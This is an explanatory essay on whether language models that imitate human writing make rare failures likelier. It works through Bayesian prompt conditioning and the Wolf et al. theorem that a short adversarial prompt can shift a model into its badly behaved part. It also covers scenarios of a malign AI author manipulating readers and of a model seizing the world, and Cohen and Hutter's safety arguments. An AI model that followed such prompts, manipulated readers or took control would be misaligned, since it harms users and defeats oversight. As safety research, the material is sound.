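# Does a language model that imitates human writing make rare human failures more dangerous?

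## What it means for a language model to imitate human writing

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers take a very large body of human writing and adjust the program, passage after passage, until it gives high probability to the words that the human authors actually wrote next. Some of those authors made mistakes, some meant harm, and some set down knowledge that a reader could use to do harm. Such passages make up a tiny share of the whole. Researchers disagree about whether a model that imitates people well keeps these failures about as rare as they are among people, or whether the wrong prompt can make them common. (The prompt, or context, is all the text the model has before it when it writes the next piece.)

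Suppose a plant that handles hazardous materials uses a language model to draft a technician's daily log. Monday's entry records an inspection as complete, though a later line shows that nobody carried it out. Wednesday's entry records that the technician silenced a recurring alarm and left the cause for the next shift. The model now has to write Thursday's entry. Very few log entries describe shortcuts like these, but this log already contains two, so its next entry is more likely to describe another than an entry by a technician we know nothing about.

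### Predicting the next word

Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, describe how language models process and generate text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), of coming next given all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

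In training, the model receives a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token the author wrote. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Averaged over many passages, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If people continue some passage with "yes" seven times in ten, the best prediction for "yes" is 70%. A perfect predictor would therefore imitate human writing in the sense that text drawn from it would have the same statistics as what people write after the same prompt. The penalty does not depend on whether a continuation is wise or foolish.

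### Why the model has to infer an author

Knowing who wrote a text makes its next word easier to predict. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small early model, on each of eight authors. In every case, the copy trained on an author's own work predicted that author's unseen text best. A single model trained on many authors' work can use only the prompt, so training pushes it towards inferring what kind of author wrote the text so far, and in what kind of situation.

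*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe a different list, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and states ten things that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels showing which type of author wrote each one.

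The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but most of the articles the network produced were coherent. Of the articles it produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author, close to the even split in the training text. After five tokens, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas manually set that state to the A-type average, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

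Andreas adds an example about rare text. A sentence that opens with the best evidence about rutabagas will seldom go on to call them sentient. But if it does, the best prediction of what follows depends on what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would write, and it no longer matters much how few people believe this.

Real authors don't recite lists, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors far less cleanly. In one sample in the paper, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she always made it for them in childhood. Later models do better. A writer for Understanding AI, the newsletter that published *The many masks LLMs wear*, gave a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) 143 words of a colleague's article that was newer than the model. The model named the colleague, but its attempt to continue the article was a poor impression. *One-shot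 Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used a model's token probabilities to judge whether two texts share an author, and found that the method improves as models grow.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given the full text of 34 recent papers on computational linguistics, named a co-author for 76% of them. It named one for 53% when given only the title and abstract, and for 12% when given only five topic keywords. Some of this success clearly comes from knowing who works on what, and a full paper provides more content as well as more style. For the plant's log, though, the model only has to recognize the type of writer, someone who cuts corners at a site that allows it, rather than name the person.

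### Overall rate and rate in context

We therefore need to distinguish a failure's overall rate, which is how often it occurs across all text, from its rate in context, which is how often it occurs after a particular prompt. The counts below are invented and group a million log entries by what the log already contained when the technician wrote each entry.

| Already in the log | Entries | Entries that record a shortcut | Rate |
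|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 990,000 | 400 | 0.04% |
| One shortcut | 9,000 | 300 | 3.3% |
| Two or more shortcuts | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| All logs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect imitator of these technicians would record a shortcut in one entry in a thousand overall, and in three entries out of ten when continuing the log from the plant. An inspector who tested it on randomly chosen logs would correctly report a rate of 0.1%, but would learn almost nothing about what to expect on Thursday. Statisticians call the step from the bottom row of the table to the row above it conditioning, which means restricting a probability to the cases that fit what is already known, here the prompt. Each further shortcut in the log changes the probability again. Shortcuts can also follow a clean log, as 400 of the thousand in the table do.

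The program that picks the tokens can change these odds with a setting called temperature, written τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 the picks follow the model's own probabilities; lower values favour the most probable continuation and suppress rare ones. If Thursday's entry were a single pick between a shortcut at 30% and a proper entry at 70%, τ = 0.5 would cut the shortcut to about 16%, and a value near zero would almost eliminate it. Real sampling goes token by token, so the calculation is more complicated. But if the failure is the more likely continuation, lowering the temperature makes it even more likely, so at τ = 0.5 a shortcut at 60% rises to about 69%.

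### Mistakes, harmful intent and disclosed knowledge

"Rare human failure" covers three rather different things.

Some human failures are mistakes made without meaning harm, as when a technician misreads a gauge or skips a check in the belief that it makes no difference. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that predicting someone's error is a different skill from being prone to it. An actress can work out which slips a careless man would make without being careless herself. So a model that writes down a wrong reading may be able to give the right one under another prompt. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run through the process that produces it, whereas a random slip is nearly unpredictable. If Kulveit is right, a good imitator will reproduce people's habitual mistakes quite specifically,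 but their random slips only as occasional, scattered errors, which sampling at a low temperature mostly removes.

**Harmful intent.** The technician falsifies the record to hide a theft or to damage the plant. Intent tends to last through a document, so a model that infers what an author is like has a lot of evidence of it. The reassuring argument is also clearest here, because if the demonstrators (the people whose behaviour the model copies) never write with such intent, the model has no example of it to follow.

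A page attached to the log explains how to defeat a safety system. A careful engineer may have written it accurately for colleagues, so the model could reproduce it without imitating anyone bad. The harm depends on who reads it. A wrong reading in the log can often be corrected at the next check, but one accurate disclosure to the wrong reader can be enough to cause harm, and that reader can keep asking the model for more.

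### From base models to assistants

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of human-written text, which makes it awkward to use. Understanding AI notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions come in lists. An assistant model is a base model trained further to answer users helpfully and to decline harmful requests. Developers usually begin this training with examples of good answers, which the model again learns to predict. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more probable. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank the answers.

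After reinforcement learning, a model's probabilities no longer track how often people write something. An output becomes likely because it scored well, whether or not a person would have written it. The leading models of 2026 have all had a great deal of this training and are no longer pure imitators. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) demonstrate this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They wrote a text in which a user promises an assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. One task was a harmless sum, and the other was a request for help with mass harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text with the side that led to the sum 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about half, as a predictor of coin flips should.

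Yet much of the imitation remains after assistant training. When the same researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model would. Marks and colleagues argue that assistant training mostly selects and refines one character from the many that a base model can write. A character (many papers say "persona") is the kind of author or speaker whose text the model is currently producing. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and they expect that much more reinforcement learning could make it less so. The question about imitation therefore concerns one stage of training, which supplies most of the model's knowledge and its stock of characters. Later training reshapes what that stage produces.

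### The robot that predicts

The disagreement predates ChatGPT. In 2020, a user of the web forum LessWrong posted a question titled *If AI is based on GPT, how to ensure its safety?* It describes a robot with an imaginary "GPT-7" for a brain. The robot predicts the next state of the world, including its own movements. When told to fetch a cup of coffee, it predicts that it will fetch one, and its motors carry out the prediction. Nobody can see how it works inside, and its creators want someone to make it safer without destroying it.

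One reply described two possibilities. The hopeful one is that the system in effect works out what a typical human would do, and does that. The less comfortable one is that the system might deeply understand all the different kinds of human and judge with sophistication which kind to mimic in which context. It would then be something alien and smarter than people, imitating them rather as a human actress might imitate animals. In the plant's log, the typical human writes Thursday's entry about 0.1% of the time, while the mimic writes it 30% of the time.

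The person who posed the question wrote in the same exchange that if the robot ever said it wanted to kill a man called Bill, it would act from then on as if it had that desire, because the sentence would now be part of the text it was continuing. Another reply suggested using this effect to make the robot helpful, by marking the training examples in which a robot is especially helpful and switching that mark on whenever the robot acts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) later developed the general strategy of choosing prompts so that the predicted text is useful, and warned that this strategy has potentially fatal safety problems of its own.

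The mimic has held up better than the typical human as a description of how these models behave, since a system that can name an author from a page or so of prose is not averaging over everyone. It is less clear what happens inside the model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that working out whom to simulate and then simulating them is probably a bad description of how these models think. The table doesn't assume that mechanism, only that the model's probabilities track the prompt.

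Imitation also doesn't settle whether the system is dangerous, because that depends on whose writing it can imitate. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that text which manipulated people and took over the world would count as a prediction error, because none of the sources would have written it. That is a fair point about feats beyond any human author, but it doesn't reassure us about skipped inspections, which people do write about.

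This has led to two positions. One is that imitation is dangerous because a prompt can select the rare contexts in which people err, act badly or disclose dangerous knowledge, and the model will then continue as those people would. The other is that a good imitator of careful people is about as safe as they are, a claim that the theorists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have put in mathematical form.

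## Theory: how a prompt can turn a rare failure into a likely one

The argument that imitation is dangerous rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The table of plant logs gave the rate in context by counting, which works only when many logs share the feature of interest, and almost no two logs share the same six sentences. To continue a long prompt well, a model has to weigh what each sentence suggests about the author, and Bayes' rule gives the weights a perfect predictor would use.

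### Updating on the prompt

Suppose that authors come in two kinds, careless and careful, and write s for the prompt. The probability that the author is careless, given the prompt, equals P(careless) × P(s | careless) / P(s). The same formula holds for careful authors, and dividing one by the other removes P(s):

P(careless | s) / P(careful | s) = [P(careless) / P(careful)] × [P(s | careless) / P(s | careful)]

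The new odds that the author is careless equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a careless author would write the prompt divided by the probability that a careful one would.

Suppose careless authors write one text in a million, and a careless author is ten times as likely as any other author to write each sentence of the prompt. A remark about silencing an alarm and leaving the cause for the next shift could easily reach that ratio, while a remark about the weather would have a ratio near one and barely change the odds that the author is careless.

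| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, careless to careful | Probability that the author is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

After four sentences, the probability of the careless author is still only 1%, and a tester who stopped there might well call the prompt harmless. Three sentences later, it is 91%. The log odds rise steadily throughout, starting at −13.8 and increasing by log 10, or 2.3, with each sentence (using natural logarithms).

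The arithmetic assumes that each sentence adds independent evidence. Six rewordings of one admission count for little more than one, because a careful author who wrote the first would probably write the rest. A sentence that a careful author is ten times more likely to write cancels one that a careless author is ten times more likely to write, so a log with seven sentences of the second kind and one of the first is back at even odds. Careless authors also don't fail in every line. If they record a shortcut in 40% of their entries, the rate in context levels off near 40%, however long the prompt gets.

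### Why the prompt has to be rare

There is a limit to how much a prompt can do, and it takes one line to prove. Pick a text at random, and let F be the event that the failure comes next. The probability that a text contains both the prompt and the failure can't exceed the probability that it contains the failure, so

P(F | s) = P(F and s) / P(s) ≤ P(F) / P(s).

The plant's logs are consistent with this limit. Shortcuts occur in 0.1% of all entries. Logs with no earlier shortcut account for 99% of entries, so their shortcut rate can be at most about 0.1%, and it is 0.04%. Logs with one earlier shortcut account for 0.9% of entries, which allows a rate of up to 11%, and the actual rate is 3.3%. Logs with two or more account for only 0.1% of entries, so the limit allows any rate, and the actual rate is 30%. In the example with the careless author, at most two texts in a million can begin with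 a prompt that raises the odds to even or higher.

This is reassuring if prompts resemble a random sample of human writing. The failure rates in context then average out to the overall rate, so contexts with high failure rates must be rare. It is much less reassuring about a particular page, because any specific page of prose is so improbable that P(F) / P(s) is far above one, and the limit then rules out nothing. Users also don't draw their prompts at random from the training text. At the plant with the bad habit, the model gets a log full of shortcuts every day.

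### A theorem about mixtures

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They write the probability that a model gives to a whole text as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt arrives. Each sentence gets a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and the model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next. P₋ is badly behaved in the sense that its average is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

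The weight α is fixed, but the weight that matters after a prompt s is

αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)],

which is Bayes' rule again, with the two parts in place of the two kinds of author. A prompt that is far more probable under P₋ than under P₊ hands nearly all the weight to P₋.

How fast this happens depends on how different the parts are. Wolf and colleagues measure the difference with KL divergence, the average log of the likelihood ratio between two distributions over text produced by the first. They call P₋ β-distinguishable from P₊ if the expected KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence stays above β after any number of sentences from P₋. Each further sentence from P₋ then adds more than β to the log odds on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by more than e^β. In the example above, β would be log 10, or about 2.3.

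Theorem 1 states that for any small number ε there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε. In other words, the whole model then behaves almost as badly as its bad part is guaranteed to. The term log 1/α is the evidence it takes to overcome the rarity of the bad part, and the other two terms cover the stretch from even odds to near certainty. The proof lets P₋ write the prompt. Since n of its sentences raise the log odds by more than βn on average, at least one text of that length must do so too.

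Rarity is a weak defence because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, log 1/α grows by 6.9, so the prompt needs 1.4 more sentences at β = 5 and about a third of a sentence more at β = 20.

Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Meta's Llama models that log 1/α is between 18 and 30, which puts α between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimate that β is between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the last two terms of the formula add up to 3.7. The required prompt length therefore ranges from (18 + 3.7)/20, or about 1.1 sentences, to (30 + 3.7)/5, or about 6.7 sentences.

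Good text in the context slows this shift. If a developer opens every prompt with text that displays good behaviour, the length in the guarantee grows in proportion to that opening. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also help, because they count as evidence for P₊. Generating n answers and keeping the best one helps little, because it adds only (log n)/β sentences to the length. For a hundred answers and β = 5, that is less than one sentence.

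### The test on Llama 2

Nobody can extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated them with two versions of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. The unaltered assistant version served as P₊. For P₋, they trained a copy of it further on short statements that express an undesired trait. The paper reports two traits in detail, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are both mild compared with the hazards people worry about in these models. For disagreeableness, the KL divergence stayed above about 20 nats per sentence over ten sampled texts, and for opposition to immigration it was about half that.

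In a second test, the assistant read longer and longer stretches of text from a disagreeable stand-in. The theory predicts that the gap between the two models' predictions should shrink in a straight line, then level off near zero. The measured gap roughly followed this pattern, and a line fitted to the first three sentences put the turning point, (log 1/α)/β, at three sentences. Wolf and colleagues also sorted the assistant's replies into good and bad by hand, 32 after each sentence of ten texts, judging each reply only by its first sentence. The replies were all good after one sentence and turned bad at about the length the fitted line predicted.

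The base version of the same model had an estimated β of only 1 to 2, about a fifth of the assistant's. Some bad replies appeared after the first sentence, and the change was gradual. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that assistant training may make bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would lower α and raise β.

For a pure imitator, the smaller β is the relevant one. With that β, a sentence multiplies the odds by roughly three to seven, so the one-in-a-million careless author would need between seven and fourteen sentences to reach even odds, still well under a page. The assistant's figure of 20 seems less applicable to human authors, because it implies a likelihood ratio of nearly 500 million per sentence, and careless technicians surely don't differ from careful ones by that much. A stand-in trained only on short statements of one trait is closer to a caricature, so the tests confirm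 the shape of the curve better than the one-to-seven range for realistic text.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 proves that a suitable prompt exists, which is a long way from proving that an ordinary user will write it. Wolf and colleagues narrow the gap a little by showing that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ would do, if one at least doubles the required length. But these are still texts from P₋. Someone who asks for help with a holiday itinerary writes nothing of the kind. The people at risk without any ill intent are those whose material already looks like the bad part, as the plant's log does, and how many of them there are is a question about users that no theorem can answer. (Measured error rates after faulty prompts come later.)

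The theorem also assumes that the better and worse sources of the training text stay distinguishable however long the text gets. The mixture formula alone assumes almost nothing, since any set of sources can be divided into better and worse. A safety trainer, for example, might write exercises in which several bad log entries come before a corrected one. The trainer is a careful author and belongs in P₊, but the exercises contain exactly the sentences that a careless technician would write. As the bad entries accumulate, the weight inside P₊ moves towards authors like the trainer, and each new entry does less to separate P₊ from P₋. The odds of P₋ over P₊ eventually level off at the ratio of careless technicians to trainers who imitate them, so the model keeps some probability of writing the corrected entry next.

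Wolf and colleagues can partly relax the assumption. The evidence in the n-th sentence can shrink like β/n^η, with η below one, because the total evidence still grows without limit, only more slowly. The guarantee no longer holds if the evidence shrinks so fast that the total levels off, as it does with the trainer.

They report that a simple classifier, reading the internal state of two Llama models, distinguished good statements from bad ones with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. This shows that the models represent the difference, but it is weaker evidence that their output is a sum of two authors' outputs, since a single careful author would also distinguish good from bad.

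Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a failure that starts with probability zero stays at zero under every prompt. A language model gives every token some probability, so exact zeros don't occur in practice, but missing knowledge comes close. Even if a prompt makes it nearly certain that the author is an expert in some hazardous field, the model can't disclose what the expert knows unless that knowledge was in its training text or the model can work it out from other facts.

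Some failures fall outside the mixture of human authors. Marks and colleagues describe how Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, called it incorrect in its answer and then called it correct again. Few people would write that. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limits in how well the model portrays a character, not to the character itself. If they are right, calculating the odds between human authors will not predict when these mistakes occur.

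### Whether real models update this way

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) later tested the Bayesian picture more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They derived a formula for how the probability of the next example should rise as similar examples accumulate in the prompt. They first tried it on small models trained on artificial text drawn equally from five random generators, so they knew each generator's true starting weight. The formula recovered roughly equal weights. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest better than three rival formulas, with an average error of 4.9% against 6.2% for the next best.

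On seven public models with between one billion and 405 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. Most differences between the formulas were too small to be meaningful, so Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian, only that their behaviour is compatible with it. They also found that assistant training lowers the starting weight of unwanted behaviour without removing the model's knowledge of it, which helps to explain why people can often get round such training. This finding agrees with the first half of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture, that the training lowers α, but does not support the second half.

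Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, refined the rate at which evidence adds up. They measured how likely the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was to answer yes-or-no questions in line with a given personality, as the prompt supplied more evidence for that personality. The log odds followed

log odds = b + cNᵏ,

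where b reflects the starting odds, N is the number of examples in the prompt, c is the strength of the evidence and k is below one. Each new example therefore counts for less than the one before. The resulting probabilities rose in the S-shape of the careless-author table, slowly at first and then abruptly. Across five personality traits, the fitted formula predicted held-out measurements with a correlation of 0.98.

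They then shifted the model's internal state directly, towards or away from the personality. If the Bayesian account is right, this should act like a change in the starting odds, and the whole curve should move sideways without changing shape. It did, within limits, and the formula predicted where the model would switch from one behaviour to the other. This tests the account more strictly than fitting one curve does, because it checks that starting odds and evidence add up separately.

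A value of k below one makes a large difference to the worked example. If k were ½ and the first sentence still multiplied the odds by ten, reaching even odds would take 36 sentences instead of six, and reaching 99% would take 64 instead of eight. Short prompts would be much safer than the simple arithmetic implies, but a prompt of several pages would still cross the threshold, with just as little warning. Bigelow and colleagues tested only small models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Their formula treats a trait as either present or absent, and it describes average behaviour better than single responses.

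The strongest evidence against exact Bayesian updating comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), which tested a consistency condition called the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and knows that the next report will move the figure to either 20% or 40%. The two must be equally likely, or the forecast should have moved already. A Bayesian learner always meets this condition when the order of the observations carries no information. In three experiments, language models violated it, and their uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

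Language models probably don't follow Bayes' rule exactly when they update on a prompt. But the argument about rare failures only needs the probability of a kind of author to rise steeply as evidence for that author accumulates, and the martingale result doesn't contradict this. It does mean that no one should trust a precise prediction, such as that a given model will switch to imitating that author at the sixth sentence and not the tenth. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) points out that the violations of the martingale property came from synthetic and toy tasks, and proposes a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they satisfy it.

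### Asking for better text than people write

The possible authors so far have all been people, but Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens when the most likely author is an AI. They treat a language model as predicting whatever text its developers' data collection would pick up, which requires some picture of the world that produced the text. A prompt works like an observation of that world, and the model's continuation reflects the sort of world in which someone would have made that observation.

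Hubinger and colleagues' simplest illustration is chess. In 1990, the best explanation of an exceptionally strong game was that exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 the best explanation of a strong enough game was that a computer had. Similarly, if a prompt calls for research far beyond what people produce, that is evidence that no person wrote the research. They saw a hint of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022, which ended a rather bland essay on the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." The example is suggestive at best, because the model had already had assistant training, which may have biased it towards describing itself, and it gave a human name when they asked for the author at the start of the essay.

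The dangerous case is a malign AI author, one that would write the text to manipulate whoever reads it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the existence of a malign AI powerful enough to plant any text it likes. Suppose the prompt presents a complete solution to a hard research problem, dated one year from now, and let p be the probability that people would produce it in that time. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the malign AI, if it existed, could almost certainly make the text appear. The odds of a malign author against a human one are then about 0.0001 to p. The probability of a malign author is therefore about 1% if p is 1 in 100, 50% if p is 1 in 10,000, and 99% if p is 1 in a million.

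From this they derive a rule that a prompt becomes unsafe once it describes something less probable than a malign AI already being at work. The relevant probabilities are the model's own, which its users may not know. Feeding the model's output back in as a new prompt increases the danger, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is less believable than the same research done at a normal pace. This can happen even if the training text contains no malign AI, as long as the model can infer that one might exist and how it might behave.

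This result depends heavily on the assumption that the malign AI would almost certainly produce this text. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, the danger point moves from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. The example also leaves out well-behaved AI systems, which could write impressive text too and would take up part of the probability. And a model's own abilities limit how clever its manipulation can be, although Hubinger and colleagues reply that one shouldn't trust even a person of ordinary intelligence who was doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. The whole account also assumes that the model reasons about hidden causes in roughly this way. It might instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, which is one possibility they list.

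They worry much less about human authors. They think text written only by people, even rare and unlikely people, is probably fairly safe. But their concern is human extinction or something close to it, which is far more severe than a falsified inspection record.

Most of their remedies try to keep a human as the likely author of the text. One could add details to the prompt that make powerful AI improbable, such as a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories, but each detail also makes the prompt itself less probable, which offsets some of the benefit. One could also train the model only on text from before powerful AI existed. The simplest remedy is never to request anything better than people could plausibly have written, but that gives up whatever the model could do beyond the human level.

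## Theory: why imitating careful people might limit the danger

The reassuring argument is that nobody has ever taken control of all humanity, so a program that copies people has no example of it to copy. Cohen (2019), in *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposed putting a group of people who were happy and earnest about following instructions in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and other files, and recording what they typed in reply. A program would learn to predict their keystrokes, and its developers would freeze it once they were satisfied. Many copies could then run at once, much faster than human thought. Cohen wanted to know whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and expected the copies to be pretty safe.

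The mathematical result Cohen had in mind is that if the program initially gives some weight to the true description of how these people behave, then after enough keystrokes its predictions come as close to the truth as one likes, even for events far in the future.

### A poor imitation of anyone

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this intuition to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person on both counts. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, better training should make this outcome less likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite must defend every step of their argument very carefully, and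 they try to rebut six such arguments.

But nobody has been in a position to take total control, so history doesn't show that people would turn it down. The first half of the argument is reassuring if the imitator has roughly human abilities. If the imitator could do much more than people can, the argument would depend on the second half, that hardly anyone wants humanity to end, which still seems safe to believe.

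One of the six stories is an extreme version of the argument that a prompt can select a rare character. Cohen and Hutter take it from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In Branwen's story, a text-writing model infers that its recent output is the opening of a tale about a superintelligence. It predicts that the superintelligence in the tale will seize the world and kill everyone, so it does the same.

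They reply first that the model has little reason to reach this conclusion by itself. People on Earth wrote its training text, and "people on Earth are writing this" explains most prompts better than "this is a superintelligence's origin story". But someone could start such a story on purpose, as the user behind ChaosGPT did in 2023 by giving an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity. So they suppose that the model does reach this conclusion. It would then be imitating a human who writes fiction. That author can write that the machine slipped past every defence and ruled the world by morning, but doesn't know how to carry out the plot. Connecting the novelist's keyboard to the internet would not supply that knowledge, and the same is true for a model that imitates the novelist.

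This reply separates intent from ability. A prompt can make a hostile character as probable as Bayes' rule allows, but the character is only as competent as the person writing the lines. That gives no protection when the plot is within the author's competence. A novelist who knows plant logs can write a falsified entry for a fictional technician that reads exactly like one in a real log. Similarly, a fictional chemist's dialogue can contain the author's real knowledge of chemistry. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators probably won't cause extinction, which leaves these smaller harms possible. They also assume a human author, but as Hubinger and colleagues warned, a prompt for superhuman work may make an AI author more likely.

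### An imitator that asks when in doubt

The argument needs an imitator that performs well even in situations its training never covered. One small error can lead to a situation the demonstrator would never have reached, where the imitator has nothing to copy. Most earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the world restarts, so errors don't carry over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dropped that assumption and designed an imitator that can call on its demonstrator at any time.

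1. The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every action after any history, and each has a prior weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that predicted the action well.
3. The imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
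4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and takes the action with that probability.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose three models of the plant's technician are still on the list when Thursday's entry is due.

| | Records a shortcut | Records a proper entry |
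|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Model B | 1% | 99% |
| Model C | 30% | 70% |
| Imitator, acting alone | 0.1% | 70% |

The imitator acts alone 70.1% of the time and asks the technician the other 29.9%. If Model B is the true one, the total chance of a shortcut is 0.1% plus 1% of 29.9%, or about 0.4%. As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the technician would. Asking can add at most that much again, so no entry becomes more than twice as likely as it would be with the technician in charge. But if Model C were the only one left, the imitator would record shortcuts 30% of the time and never ask, because it copies a careless technician as closely as a careful one.

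Cohen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three fussy clients. They used about half a million possible models of the employee. A client leaves for good once the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, and a request came in on about three-eighths of them. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

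### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time, and that the true model stays on the list for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Their Theorem 5, which they call "Preserving Unlikeliness", concerns bad events. In words, if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator, provided that the true model stays on the list. In symbols, let p be the probability of the event within t steps under the demonstrator, and let D mean that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays on the list. Then

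P(D) ≤ t²s / [log(t²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3)]³,

where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12) and |A| is the number of possible actions.

In the easiest case, with one step, two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is 2 × 10¹² × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. A probability can't exceed one, so the bound is informative only if the expression in square brackets is larger than the cube root of s, about 169,000. That requires p to be below about 10 to the power of −73,000, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 250,000 times in a row. Even then, up to α/w = 1% of cases fall outside the guarantee, because the true model may have dropped off the list. A smaller α reduces that 1% but makes s larger. With α = 10⁻⁸, at most one case in a million is excluded, but p has to be below about 10 to the power of −730 million.

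These numbers result more from a loose bound than from a bad algorithm. For a single step, the simple argument from the table already limits the increase to a factor of two. The theorem is meant for long runs, where such factors could multiply. It relies on a limit on how much the imitator will query over its lifetime, which is enormous here, although one step can use only a tiny part of it. The theorem can't provide a safety figure for a plant, but it proves for the first time that imitation can keep unlikely events unlikely in a world that never restarts.

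It also needs strong assumptions. The original list has to include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many realistic settings. The developer has to set α below w without knowing w, and they can offer no general guidance on estimating it. The world has to respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator took it. The demonstrator has to remain available, and their behaviour must not depend on who acted earlier.

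Ordinary language models don't query the demonstrator in this way. Their next-token probabilities always add up to one, so none is left over for a query. An ideal predictor that gave equal weight to the three models in the table would average them, and so would record a shortcut about 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the cautious imitator acting alone. An assistant model may well write "Shall I check this with your supervisor?", but it does so because training made that sentence likely, and no rule makes it check whenever plausible models of a careful person disagree.

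### Three meanings of "average human"

The claim that a good imitator is about as safe as the average human could mean at least three things. The first two figures below come from the invented plant logs, and the third is invented for an engineer known to be careful.

| Meaning of "average human" | Chance of a shortcut on Thursday |
|---|---|
| The average over all writers and all logs | 0.1% |
| The typical technician continuing a log like this one | 30% |
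| A chosen careful engineer who takes over this log | 0.5% |

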